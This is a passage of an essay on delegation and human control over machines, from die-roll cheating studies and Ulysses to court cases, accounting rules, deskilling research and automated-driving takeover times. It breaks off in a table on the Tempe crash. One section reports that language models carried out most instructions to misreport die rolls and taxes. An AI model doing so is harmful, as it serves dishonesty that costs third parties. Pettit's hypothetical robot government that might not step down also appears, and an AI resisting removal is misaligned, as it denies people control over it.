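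An orchestra's conductor makes none of the sound, yet she does well by all these measures. The performance is valuable, it reflects her decisions about tempo and balance, and it rests on years of study she chose to undertake. She delegates the playing but still does much of the controlling, because she listens and corrects throughout the concert. Now suppose the orchestra knows the symphony so well that it would play it the same way without her. The concert is just as good, and she could still stop the players with a gesture, but much less of the performance is her achievement.

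A manager is usually less directly involved in the work. If she hired the engineers, settled a quarrel that was about to break up the team and fought for its budget, she can claim some credit for the bridge they built. She can claim very little if she only signed their drawings, as Aghion and Tirole's uninformed principal approves whatever the agent proposes, even though she had the same right to refuse in both cases.

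How much a person achieves with an automated tool depends on which part of the work the tool leaves to them. Danaher and Nyholm compare engineers who design a car that machines then build with people who build a car that an algorithm designed. Intuitively, the engineers achieve more. A wildlife photographer who lies in wet reeds for three mornings to photograph a kingfisher loses little of her achievement by letting her camera focus automatically. Someone who types one line into an image generator also gets a picture of a kingfisher, but with almost no effort, and most of the detail comes from the machine. He has some control over the picture because he can reject it and ask for another, but that hardly makes it an achievement.

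Effort is the most awkward of these measures. A man who digs a ditch with a spoon while an excavator sits idle beside him works harder than the excavator's driver but doesn't achieve more. Effort seems to count when the task requires it, or when the difficulty is part of the point, as in Go or mountaineering. A climber who takes a helicopter to the summit misses what she came for, but a doctor who takes it to reach a patient loses nothing. The argument is therefore most persuasive for activities that people do partly for their own sake, and paid work is often a mix of these and tasks done only for their results.

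A reply, *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, grants that automation may make work less meaningful, but argues that the concept of "gaps" is ambiguous and that such gaps are less worrying than the general threat to meaningful work. One achievement can also shrink while another grows. A composer who no longer copies out orchestral parts by hand has lost a laborious task that few people admired, but may have time to finish another quartet.

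### Whether others care who did it

The father's third thought was about his daughter. The evidence on this is indirect, from an experiment on loans rather than birthday cakes. In a trust game, one player can entrust money to another, who then decides whether to give some back. *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026) used a modified version with lenders and borrowers. Borrowers were less likely to repay if the lender had delegated the decision to lend, and less likely still if the delegate was an algorithm rather than a person. The financial incentives and what the players could observe were the same throughout. Borrowers explained that the lender had made little effort and wasn't really involved. Lenders were more willing to delegate to an algorithm than to a person, even though delegating to an algorithm reduced repayment more.

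Fear of the machine is an unlikely explanation, because a borrower deciding whether to repay already has the money. Such fear seems to matter more in the games described in PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026), where people cooperated less when they knew ChatGPT was making the other player's choices. They expected it to be selfish, and both players lost money as a result. In *Human Trust in AI* (2026), a survey of recent experiments, Irlenbusch argues that the evidence challenges simple accounts of "algorithm aversion", a general reluctance to rely on algorithms. The lenders' own preference for algorithms also fits this view.

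The borrowers' explanation deserves some suspicion, since anyone who keeps a lender's money has a motive to find fault with the lender. The experiment also doesn't show that taking part matters in itself to the lender, who may care only about the money she fails to get back. But it does show a drawback that better delegation may not remove, because an algorithm that picked borrowers more accurately would still not have given them the lender's attention.

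### Cheating by instruction

Taking part can also change how the delegator behaves. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked people to report ten die rolls that only they could see. Participants earned one US cent for reporting a one, two for a two, and so on up to six, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a machine to do it in one of three ways.

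| Method | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll | 95% |
| Rules | Told the machine what to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Training examples | Chose one of three sets of example reports | about 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The first experiment randomly assigned 597 people to these methods. In the second, which had 801 people, those offered a machine could choose to report the rolls themselves instead. About half delegated, and the shares of honest people among them were much the same.

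Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to people finding it morally easier to lie when they can get the lie told without spelling it out. Someone writing rules has to tell the machine to report a six when the die shows a two, but someone setting the dial only has to ask for profit. Ignorance doesn't explain the results for training examples, because a separate group generally predicted correctly how a machine trained on each set would behave. Someone who chose the set in which every report was a six could expect sixes, so she had about as much control over the result as someone who wrote rules, but she was less closely involved in the lie. The dial's format may account for part of the fall in honesty, since only one of its seven settings asked purely for accuracy. However, the main findings held when the analysis used the numbers reported instead of classifying people as honest or dishonest.

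Delegating to a machine did not by itself make people ask for more cheating. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about 25 per cent described their own instructions as asking for some dishonesty, and in the die game there was no evidence that they asked this more of machines than of people. In a version about declaring income for tax, though, they asked machines to declare slightly less of it, 82.9 per cent on average against 85.0 per cent when they instructed people.

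Human and machine delegates differed far more in what they did than in the instructions they received. People carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. Four language models released in 2023 and 2024 carried out about 95 per cent of them in the die game and 60 per cent in the tax version. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of each instruction reduced the models' compliance more than any other warning tested. A person given a dishonest task may refuse out of conscience even if the delegator's own conscience fails, but the delegator can't count on a machine to refuse.

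After trying the task themselves and delegating it to both kinds of agent, 74 per cent of participants said they would rather do it themselves in future. The preference was strongest among honest participants, but most of those who cheated also had it. This preference comes closer to measuring a wish to exercise control than the price of a decision right does, although participants gave up nothing by stating it.

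### When wanting full control is a fault

Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, doubts that exercising control is simply good, so that more of it would always be better. He treats control as having several aspects: whether a thing follows one's wishes, how well one understands it, and whether one can monitor it, intervene in it, and change or stop it. Complete control means having all of these fully, in every sort of circumstance. Complete control over a mere tool is typically useful, and it doesn't need to be good in itself. Many philosophers regard control over oneself as a virtue and good in itself, but it is wrong to want complete control over another person.

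A manager who rewrites every email her assistant sends and decides when he may go to lunch exercises a great deal of control, and she would be a better manager if she exercised less. The value of achievement is also a reason for her to exercise less. If doing difficult work of her own is good for her, it is good for him too, and he can't take credit for work she takes back. Anyone who delegates to a person therefore has a reason to allow some discretion, and that reason doesn't apply when delegating to a thermostat.

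Nyholm extends the worry to robots that look and behave like people, such as Hiroshi Ishiguro's "Erica". Wanting complete control over such a robot may be bad because it symbolises control over a person, or it may at least be in poor taste. The objection is fairly weak if the robot has no interests of its own, because switching it off mid-sentence wrongs nobody. It would be stronger if people who got used to commanding humanlike robots began to treat other people the same way.

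He also suggests that control over an AI system may share the value of self-control if the system counts as part of the user's own agency. The viewer who set her streaming service to favour classic films is a modest example. If she had relied on willpower every evening, she would have exercised more self-control but probably had less control over herself as a result. So having control can matter more than the effort of exercising it, even where control is most plausibly good in itself.

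### Saving control for what matters

Nobody can attend to everything, so a defender of delegation can accept that exercising control is valuable and still recommend handing tasks over. The father who orders a cake for economic reasons may spend the afternoon building a treehouse with his daughter, which he would much rather do himself. On this reply, people can use the value of exercising control to decide which tasks to keep.

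People seem to keep control partly for its own sake. In *The value of decision-making power in social decisions* (Hausfeld, Fischbacher and Knoch, 2020), participants divided 200 points among four people. The deciding player could give everyone 50, or give 90 each to herself and a possible delegate and 10 to each of the others. She could also pass the choice to the delegate, which brought her a bonus or a penalty of up to 20 points. Of the 70 people analysed, 51 per cent were willing to give up at least one point to keep the choice, and more than 85 per cent never gave up points to pass it on. Those who consistently preferred one division, whether equal or selfish, kept the choice more often than those who wavered.

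However, the sorting was far from perfect. Hausfeld and colleagues also let people choose three numbers on a die, which made no difference to anyone's prospects, and those who kept the first decision tended to keep this one too. People want to decide partly for the sake of deciding, even when little is at stake. Someone who feels this strongly may hold on to trivial tasks and have less time for the ones she cares about.

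The reply also assumes that the person who gives up a task chose to delegate it. That is true of the father, but not of a warehouse worker whose employer buys software that plans her route between the shelves. She used to plan it herself and was good at it. Now she follows arrows on a screen, and when she finishes sooner, the software sends her another list.

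## Must the delegator be able to step in?

The warehouse worker can't overrule the software that plans her route, but her employer may be able to. If he can switch it off in the middle of a shift, nobody in this debate would deny that he controls the routes. Suppose instead that his contract lets him drop the software only at an annual review, or that he can never drop it but the supplier adapts it whenever he has good reason to want a change. Whether he controls the routes in these cases depends on how far control requires the ability to step in.

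Frankfurt's coasting driver sets the strictest standard, which only the employer with the switch meets. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio wanted a shut-down button for drones but only a reversible decision for office lights, so they might accept the annual review if the software did little harm in a year. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't require the delegator to be able to intervene. For them, even software that the delegator can never drop could be under human control if it met their tracking and tracing conditions.

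People sometimes give up the ability to step in because they want more control. If they succeed, Frankfurt's requirement is too strong, at least for some kinds of control.

### Ulysses and the drinks cabinet

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses has to sail past the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths. He wants to hear the song and survive, so he plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast and orders them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. He does beg, they tighten the ropes, and the ship sails on. The political theorist Jon Elster made the story a standard example of "binding oneself" in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979).

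While he is tied to the mast, Ulysses cannot change the ship's course, whatever he shouts, just as the learner in the dual-control car could not have turned left. But the ship is following his plan, so its course still depends on what he decided earlier. If he had decided that morning to put wax in his own ears too, or to take another route, the crew would have followed that plan instead.

*The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017) recounts a more domestic example from Pettit. A man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and makes him promise not to return it until at least twenty-four hours after he asks for it. One evening he asks, and the friend refuses. On Pettit's view, the friend has restricted the man's choice but hasn't dominated him, because the man set the terms of the refusal. If the friend had kept the key out of irritation, or because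 he had decided that the man ought to drink less, the same refusal would have been domination. Pettit gives a parallel case in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, in which someone who spends too much on impulsive weekends abroad hands over his passport, to be returned only at a week's notice.

Unlike Ulysses, the drinker can always undo his arrangement if he is willing to wait. The delay makes his drinking depend more on his plans and less on how he feels that evening. Suppose he feels like drinking on ten evenings a month and gives in on six of them when he keeps the key himself. If only one urge in ten lasts until the following evening, having to wait a day cuts the six evenings to one. He can still serve wine at dinner on Saturday by asking for the key on Friday.

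### Control at a moment and control over time

The drinker seems to have both less control and more. There is no contradiction, because he has less at one time and more over a longer period. Control at a moment is what the simple conditional describes. Control over a period needs a definition of its own:

*S has control of X over a period if S can settle, by decisions made before or during that period, how X goes over the period as a whole.*

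When the drinker had the key, he could choose each evening whether to open the cabinet, but he regularly drank more in a month than he meant to. Now that he doesn't have it, he can't open the cabinet at nine on Tuesday, but he can decide how much he drinks in November.

If he could easily have resisted drinking but didn't bother, he had control all along and failed to exercise it, since nothing forced him to open the cabinet. Handing over the key then only makes things easier for him. It is less convincing to say he had control if his resolve reliably collapses when the craving starts. His resolve at breakfast is then no more use to him than the shopkeeper's memory of her alarm code was on quiet mornings.

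Ulysses at the mast wants very much to be untied, so why should his earlier wish to stay bound count for more? Frankfurt gave one answer in another essay, *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), where he observed that people can want not to be moved by some of their own desires. An unwilling addict, for example, craves the drug but wants not to act on the craving. On this view, the ropes don't thwart Ulysses, because they hold back a desire that he himself disowns.

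That answer works for the Sirens, whose song causes the desire and would kill him. It works less well when someone has simply changed his mind. Suppose the drinker decides in June, sober and after some thought, that he was too strict in January. Under the twenty-four-hour rule, he asks for the key, waits a day and gets it back. If he had told his friend never to return it, the friend would be enforcing a decision the drinker no longer agrees with. The drinker would have given up control over the rest of the year as well as over the evening.

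The drinks cabinet example therefore supports Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio. Being able to reverse the decision is enough for control over the month, and being able to step in at once would defeat the purpose. The example is only a weak argument against Frankfurt, who was explaining what makes a movement someone's action while it is happening. That depends on control at the moment, which the man without the key lacks.

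The Ulysses case gives more support to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. His crew act on his reason for staying alive and ignore his pleas, rather as Lucy's car swerved to get her home when she meant to drive straight on. But the crew respond to only one of his reasons. If he saw a rock that the helmsman had missed and shouted a warning, they wouldn't hear it and would tie him tighter. The wax that protects them from the Sirens also blocks anything else he might need to tell them. That risk is reasonable for a short passage with a known danger, but it would be reckless for the whole journey home.

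### When the terms turn out wrong

The passport example raises the same difficulty in a more ordinary form. On Thursday the owner learns that his mother is dangerously ill abroad, and he wants to fly that night. The terms require a week's notice, but most people would prefer a friend who responded to a good reason that the terms left out and handed over the passport. But then the owner depends on his friend's opinion of what counts as an emergency, and he made the rule so that nobody would have to judge his reasons for travelling. He could add an exception for emergencies, but he could probably describe many things as emergencies when he wanted a weekend in Lisbon.

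The same choice arises with machines. A safe with a time lock can't withhold the passport out of spite or be talked into opening early, but it also won't open early if its owner's mother is dying. A more discerning machine might open in that case, but its owner would be relying on its judgement, as he relied on his friend's.

The drinker's control also depends on what keeps his friend to the terms. Simpson stresses that, for Pettit, a delegate's own conscience is not enough, just as the master's kindness was not enough to free the slave. Yet a promise between friends works mainly through conscience. If the drinker really controls what his friend does with the key, it must be partly because he could act if the friend kept it for a week, for example by calling a locksmith. He gives up the ability to open the cabinet tonight, but he needs some power to enforce the arrangement.

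Pettit reaches a similar conclusion about government. In discussing how citizens might control a state that has power over them, he considers a state run by a robot with no will of its own, designed to do everything the citizens might wish. He thinks no robot could keep the law up to date as technology, culture and people's ideas of their own interests changed. Even if one could, he argues, people would need a way to question the arrangement and decide whether to keep it. Otherwise later generations would live under the will of whoever introduced it.

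A better robot might overcome the first problem but not the second, so the second is a serious objection to the idea that answering to human reasons is enough for control. A defender could reply that a perfectly responsive robot would step down as soon as people had good reason to want it gone. But if the robot didn't step down, people would have to accept its conclusion that they had no such reason. They could test that conclusion only if they could remove the robot anyway.

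Pettit wants citizens to have a power that they mostly don't use. According to Simpson, Pettit holds that the people control a government through their disposition to resist it, by voting, by protest and, in the last resort, by revolution. This disposition is close to Frankfurt's readiness to intervene, but it belongs to a whole population and may take months or years to have any effect. Simpson objects that people who can combine against a government can also combine against any one of their neighbours, so nobody is free in Pettit's sense. That would be a problem for Pettit's theory of freedom, but it would not show that the people lack control of their government.

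### The speeding driver and the army pilot

Courts have had to decide who is responsible for a machine's mistakes without first settling what control is. In New Jersey in the 1960s, police radar caught Milton Packin driving at 69 miles an hour in a 50 zone. Packin blamed his cruise control, which he said had been repaired early that morning. He said he set it at 50 and the car then "took off". He hadn't looked at the speedometer after setting it, but he claimed he was already stopping, or had stopped, when a state trooper flagged him down. He argued that the device had been driving the car, and that in any case he had intended to obey the limit.

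The Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey rejected both arguments in *State v. Packin* (1969). Judge Labrecque wrote that a motorist who entrusts his car to an automatic device is still "driving" it. For the sake of public safety, a motorist can't escape his legal duties "by delegating a task he normally would perform to a mechanical device". The offence did not require intent to speed, so setting the dial to 50 was no defence.

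These reasons concern liability, and they would apply even to a driver who could do nothing about his speed. But the judges evidently also thought it mattered that Packin could have stepped in. He had relied on *State v. Kremer* (1962), a Minnesota case about a driver who went through a flashing signal because his brakes failed without warning and through no fault of his own. The judges thought that case irrelevant because Kremer had no opportunity to correct the fault, whereas Packin "had but to touch the brake". They didn't have to decide about a driver whose cruise control and brakes fail together. Their general statement about delegation suggests they would have convicted him, though their treatment of *Kremer* suggests they might not have.

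Packin could have slowed down at any time, so he had control of the car on the simple conditional. On the stricter account he had less control, because he wasn't watching the speedometer and might not have noticed the fault in time. His cruise control had come back from repair that morning, which gave him a particular reason to check it.

A similar lapse had much worse results on 18 July 1947, when an American army fighter flying under "robot control" hit a small private aeroplane over Wauseon, Ohio. Walter Hyde, 23, and his passenger, Joanne Kyle, 18, died. The army pilot testified that he had looked in every direction at fifteen-second intervals and had never seen the other plane. He didn't know he had hit one until he got back to base. At 220 miles an hour, his plane would have covered more than nine-tenths of a mile between looks.

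In *Brouse v. United States* (1949), the federal District Court for the Northern District of Ohio found the pilot's side negligent. Judge Freed called the duty to keep a proper and constant lookout on a plane under robot control "unavoidable", especially when the plane is crossing an established airway. He was sure that a proper lookout would have prevented the collision. That assumes the pilot could have taken over in time, since there is little point in making someone watch for danger he can't act on. Although the autopilot was flying the plane, the pilot still had to remain able to intervene.

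Both judgments therefore fit the view that people can keep control of a machine while it does the work. But they are weaker evidence than they look, because people can be legally liable for things they didn't control. In *Brouse* the United States had to pay the families a little under $20,000 for the two deaths and the wrecked plane, though no official in Washington could have turned the fighter that morning. The government was liable because the law under which the families sued makes it responsible for its employees' negligence, not because it could have intervened.

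### Investors and their managers

Accountants also need to know who has control, and for them the answer doesn't depend on anyone's fault. A company must include in its own accounts the assets, debts and profits of any other company it controls. The rules that many countries use are in the IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 10 Consolidated Financial Statements* (2011), or IFRS 10. Under it, an investor controls a company only if it meets three conditions:

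- It has power over the company, meaning existing rights that give it the current ability to direct the activities that significantly affect the company's returns.
- Its own returns from the company can vary with how well the company does.
- It can use its power to affect those returns.

An investor has this power even if it has never used its rights. Evidence that it has been directing the company helps to show that it has the power, but doesn't prove it. Few official rules come so close to defining control as the ability to direct something, whether or not that ability is used.

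An investor that appoints a manager to make decisions on its behalf must treat the rights it has delegated as its own. The manager is an agent and does not control the company by exercising those rights. The investor keeps control even if the manager makes every decision.

It is sometimes hard to tell whether a manager is an agent. Accountants look at how much authority he has, how he earns his money, what rights other people hold and how much of his own money is at stake. PKF's *IFRS 10 Consolidated Financial Statements Snapshot*, an accounting firm's summary, points out that they can skip this analysis if one party has a substantive right to remove him without cause. The holder must be able to use that right in practice. It may not count if removing the manager would bring a heavy financial penalty, or if nobody else is able and willing to do his job.

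The words "without cause" matter as much. In one of the standard's examples, a fund manager owns 20 per cent of the fund he runs, and the other investors can dismiss him only for breach of contract, so he controls the fund. In another, he has the same stake, but an independent board decides each year whether to reappoint him and could easily find a replacement, so he is an agent. He might buy and sell the same shares in both cases. The difference is whether someone else can remove him simply because they want the fund run differently.

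Under the standard, a right to dismiss a manager for breach is "protective", and protective rights alone do not give an investor power. A lender's rights over a borrower are often of this kind. If the borrower breaks the terms of the loan and the lender's rights become exercisable, control of the company must be reassessed. The distinction is also useful outside accounting, because someone who can only stop a machine when it goes wrong can protect herself from it but may have no say in what it does the rest of the time.

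Under the standard, if several investors must act together to direct a company, none of them controls it individually. By that test, a tenant with one vote in 201 does not control her heating, though all the tenants together may.

The treatment of delay is especially relevant to the drinks cabinet. Suppose shareholders can change a company's policies only at a meeting, and calling one takes thirty days. A majority shareholder has power from the day it gets its shares, because it can still act by the time a decision is needed. An investor with a binding contract to buy the majority in twenty-five days also has power already, since the existing shareholders can't hold a meeting before then. An investor whose purchase is six months away doesn't yet have power. The investor must be able to act in time for the decisions that matter, and a month is soon enough for decisions about a company's policies.

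IFRS 10 is good evidence that experienced people find it workable to treat control as a capacity that can go unused and be delegated. But it was written to decide which companies belong in which accounts, so it isn't a general theory of control. A trustee who can do what she likes with a fund but gains nothing from it doesn't "control" it under the standard, though in ordinary English she plainly does. The standard also puts more weight on rights than on understanding. A majority owner who approves whatever the managers propose, because she can't follow their reports, may well control the company under IFRS 10, but Aghion and Tirole would say that the managers have most of the real authority.

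### Companies that never use their power

The American dispute about "joint employers" has gone the other way. A company can count as a joint employer of workers whom another firm hires and pays. It may then have to bargain with their union and answer to the National Labor Relations Board, a federal agency, for unfair treatment of them. In the best-known case, an agency called Leadpoint supplied workers to sort rubbish at a California recycling plant run by Browning-Ferris. The contract allowed Browning-Ferris to reject any worker for any reason and barred Leadpoint from paying the workers more than Browning-Ferris paid its own staff for similar work.

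The law firm Franczek's *NLRB Finalizes Rule Reinstating 2020 Joint Employer Standard* explains that the Board had generally looked for direct and immediate control when deciding whether a company was a joint employer. In 2015, when it decided that Browning-Ferris was one, it began to count indirect control and contractual authority that a company had never exercised. A federal appeals court agreed in 2018 that the Board could consider unused authority. According to HR Law Watch's *NLRB Formally Withdraws Biden Era Joint Employer Standard* (2026), the Board then issued a rule in 2020 that required a company to possess and exercise "substantial direct and immediate control" over essential terms of employment, such as pay, hours and hiring.

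The Board changed its mind again in 2023. Its new rule would have made a company a joint employer if it had the right to control any of the workers' conditions, even if that control was indirect or never exercised (Baker Donelson, *Relief for Employers*). A federal court in Texas struck the rule down on 8 March 2024, before it took effect (National Labor Relations Board, 2026). In February 2026 the Board formally restored the text of the 2020 rule. Bloomberg Government's *NLRB Formalizes Return of First Trump Joint Employer Rule* (2026) called this step purely ministerial, since the 2020 rule had remained in force throughout.

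Under the restored rule, unused authority can strengthen evidence that a company actually exercises direct control, but it can't make the company a joint employer by itself, according to Holland & Knight (2026). In March 2026, a union's challenge to the 2020 rule was pending before the federal appeals court in Washington.

The 2020 rule treats possessing control and exercising it as two separate things and requires both. If it were instead a definition of having control, it would be an example of what Morriss called the exercise fallacy. The Board can accept that Browning-Ferris had the power to keep a worker out of its plant and still decide that this is not enough to impose a duty to bargain. One decent reason for that decision is that contracts contain many rights nobody expects to use, and a company might otherwise have to negotiate with another company's employees because of a standard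 clause. Another is that a record of use is good evidence that a company really has the power its contract describes.

The case for counting unused power is that it can affect workers every day. An agency that knows its client may reject anyone has a reason not to send people the client might dislike, so the client may never need to reject them. The pay ceiling is even harder to fit into a test that requires a company to use its power. Browning-Ferris only had to agree to the ceiling once, and after that it limited wages every payday without further action by the company, much as Ulysses' orders stayed in force after he gave them.

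If the law is meant to let workers bargain with whoever can settle their pay, a company's power to step in matters more than whether it has used that power. Leadpoint's managers could agree with the union that the sorters deserve another dollar an hour. But if the raise put their pay over the ceiling, the sorters would get it only if Browning-Ferris agreed.

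## Does the ability to step in survive disuse?

Browning-Ferris could have left its contractual right to reject workers unused for ten years and still have used it the next day, but an ability may fade with disuse. People who hand tasks to machines usually count on being able to take them back, and the right to take the wheel doesn't help someone who can no longer drive. If control is a capacity that a person can have without exercising it, it matters how long that capacity lasts without use.

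In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) gave two reasons to doubt that the ability to step in survives disuse. Bainbridge, a psychologist, was writing about the people who operate industrial plants. Engineers had automated these plants partly because they thought operators were unreliable. But they left the operators with the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, which often included taking over when something went wrong.

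Her first reason was that skills decay without practice. An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new level of output with very few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and the output swings around the target. An operator who has spent years watching a machine make the adjustments may become a beginner again. When he takes over and the readings swing, he can't easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or his own adjustments. His knowledge of the plant also fades when he doesn't use it.

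The second reason was that someone who hasn't been doing a task lacks the picture of it needed to take over. An operator running a plant by hand keeps in mind what he has just predicted and decided, and what he plans to do next. Bainbridge called this "working storage". It takes time to build, so operators of manual plants might come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must take over from a machine at once doesn't have that time, however skilled he is. He probably also needs more skill than usual, because something has usually gone wrong when he has to step in.

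Skill fades over months or years, but a person can lose awareness of what is happening in the few seconds it takes to read a text message. Researchers have tried to measure both losses.

### Colonoscopies without the software

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the patient's bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on her screen. In the combined results of 20 randomised trials, the software raised the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors who had become used to the software performed when it was off.

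Four Polish centres installed the software in late 2021 for a trial in which it ran on some days and not on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months or so before installation with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before installation and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards. If the two groups of patients were alike, then in about 60 of every 1,000 patients the doctors were now missing adenomas they would previously have found. But the margin of error is wide, and the true fall could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

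The two groups may not have been alike. Nobody randomly chose which doctors would get the software, so anything else that changed that winter might explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, with and without the software, rose from 795 to 1,382. The extra patients may have had fewer adenomas. The doctors may also have worked faster, but the study has no record of how long they spent looking. Rates fell furthest at the two centres where they had been highest, which tends to happen when high rates are partly luck. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for unrecorded differences.

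In the later period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients with the software on, compared with 28.4 per cent without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had got worse, and that trials of such software may therefore exaggerate its benefits. But fewer adenomas among the later patients would also explain the figure, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

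Disuse in the ordinary sense is an unlikely cause, because the doctors hadn't stopped practising. They did 648 unassisted examinations in the later period, only somewhat fewer than before. Budzyń and colleagues doubt that the skills of such experienced doctors would change much in a few months. They suspect that people who get used to a machine's help become less motivated, less focused and less responsible without it. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the fall pointed to "a genuine change in behavior". If so, the doctors would have kept most of their skill at recognising adenomas but lost some of the readiness that Frankfurt required of his coasting driver, because they were looking less hard.

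### What pilots keep and what they forget

Airline pilots have delegated much more of their work, and for longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, into a simulator and took away their automatic systems one at a time.

The pilots' hand-flying was mostly sound. All 16 had learned to fly by hand using only the basic instruments, though only two still practised it even occasionally. With both the autopilot and the display that shows a pilot how to steer turned off, they strayed from one of 48 assigned courses during arrival. They missed seven of 48 assigned speeds, compared with four when the autopilot was on, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

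They did much worse at the thinking that flying by hand requires. Casner and colleagues asked them to navigate by radio beacon, a skill none of them had kept up, without the computer that normally follows the route. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune in the beacon, so they hadn't forgotten how the equipment worked. But seven misjudged the point at which a pilot must abandon a landing if she can't see the runway, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error.

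The researchers also disabled the warning system and fed the pilots false airspeed readings. Every pilot noticed something was wrong. Fifteen still followed the false readings until the stall warning went off, and half set it off between 4 and 13 times before they sorted out the problem.

Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they can't show that these pilots had ever been better at any of this. In an older experiment, published in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to a good standard, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' physical flying skills had declined surprisingly little, but their memory for procedures and their sense of where the aircraft was had deteriorated significantly. Fine physical skills seem to last better than Bainbridge expected, but she was more accurate in predicting that knowledge would fade.

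Pilots whose thoughts wandered more in the simulator also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and had more trouble with the false airspeed (0.76). Casner and colleagues think that pilots who follow what the automatic systems are doing may keep their thinking skills, while those who let their minds drift may lose them. But the study had only 16 pilots and no earlier tests, so it could just as well be that better pilots concentrate more. If Casner and colleagues are right, people keep the ability to control something partly by controlling it. Having control would still differ from using it, as fitness differs from exercise, but someone who stopped using it entirely would eventually have less of it.

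### Programmers who learn with an assistant

The pilots had once been able to manage without their computers. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people who were doing a task for the first time. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two exercises with a Python software library that none of them had used before. A randomly chosen half could ask an AI assistant capable of writing complete, correct answers. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

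The programmers with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average, out of 27, and weren't significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to the programmers without AI having made more errors and had to fix them. Finding errors is also the skill a person most needs to step in when a machine's code fails.

Recordings of the programmers' screens showed that they had used the assistant in very different ways.

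| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

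These groups are tiny and self-selected, so the more curious programmers may simply have asked better questions. Still, the two people with the highest scores had delegated the writing almost as fully as the four who scored 39 per cent, but then spent a few minutes working out what the code they had been given did.

The quiz covered ideas that participants had used only minutes earlier, as Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, points out in its summary. So the experiment measured how much people learned in an hour, not whether they lost skills they already had. This bears on a worry that Bainbridge reported about the automated plants of her day. The plants were "riding on their skills", meaning those of the former manual operators who supervised them, and the next generation of supervisors would not have those skills. Shen and Tamkin used a chat assistant, and they expect a greater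 loss of learning with agents that do the work with hardly any questions from the programmer.

### Seconds to take over

The best measurements of the fast loss come from automated driving. Some cars let the driver look away from the road as long as she resumes driving when the car signals her to. The time she needs to resume driving is called her takeover time.

In the experiments that Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton reviewed in 2017, drivers needed about three seconds on average to take over, usually with a hazard approaching. When Eriksson and Stanton asked drivers in a simulator to take over without an emergency, the drivers took from about two seconds to about 26. A car travelling at 110 kilometres an hour covers roughly 90 metres in three seconds and nearly 800 metres in 26.

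An average is a poor guide to whether a particular driver will take over in time. Martens and Zhang (2020) make this point in *Transition from automated to manual driving* about an analysis of 129 studies that they had worked on. The analysis used the mean time from each experiment, so individual drivers may have taken much longer, and the drivers who crash are the outliers. Suppose 95 drivers in a hundred need three seconds and the other five need 15. The average is 3.6 seconds, but even a ten-second warning would come too late for those five. People in experiments also know they are in a test.

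Martens and Zhang add that how quickly a driver takes over does not show how well she then drives. Sekadakis and Yannis's newer *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving* combined 51 studies and found that an alert cut takeover time by 64.7 per cent, and that displays projected at the driver's eye level cut it by 14.8 per cent. But according to a summary by NRSO, the road safety observatory of the National Technical University of Athens, shorter takeover times went with harsher acceleration and more wandering within the lane. A driver can take the wheel within a second, before she knows how to respond. Pipkorn and colleagues found that drivers may need at least 15 seconds before they watch the road as fully as in ordinary driving, five times the three-second average for taking over.

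### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car that Uber had converted to drive itself killed a 49-year-old woman as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The job of the operator in the driver's seat was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs the last few seconds from the car's data and a camera facing the operator.

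| Before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 seconds | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.6 to 1.2 seconds | Reclassifies her, at times as an unknown object and as a cyclist, and never correctly predicts her path | Looking down |
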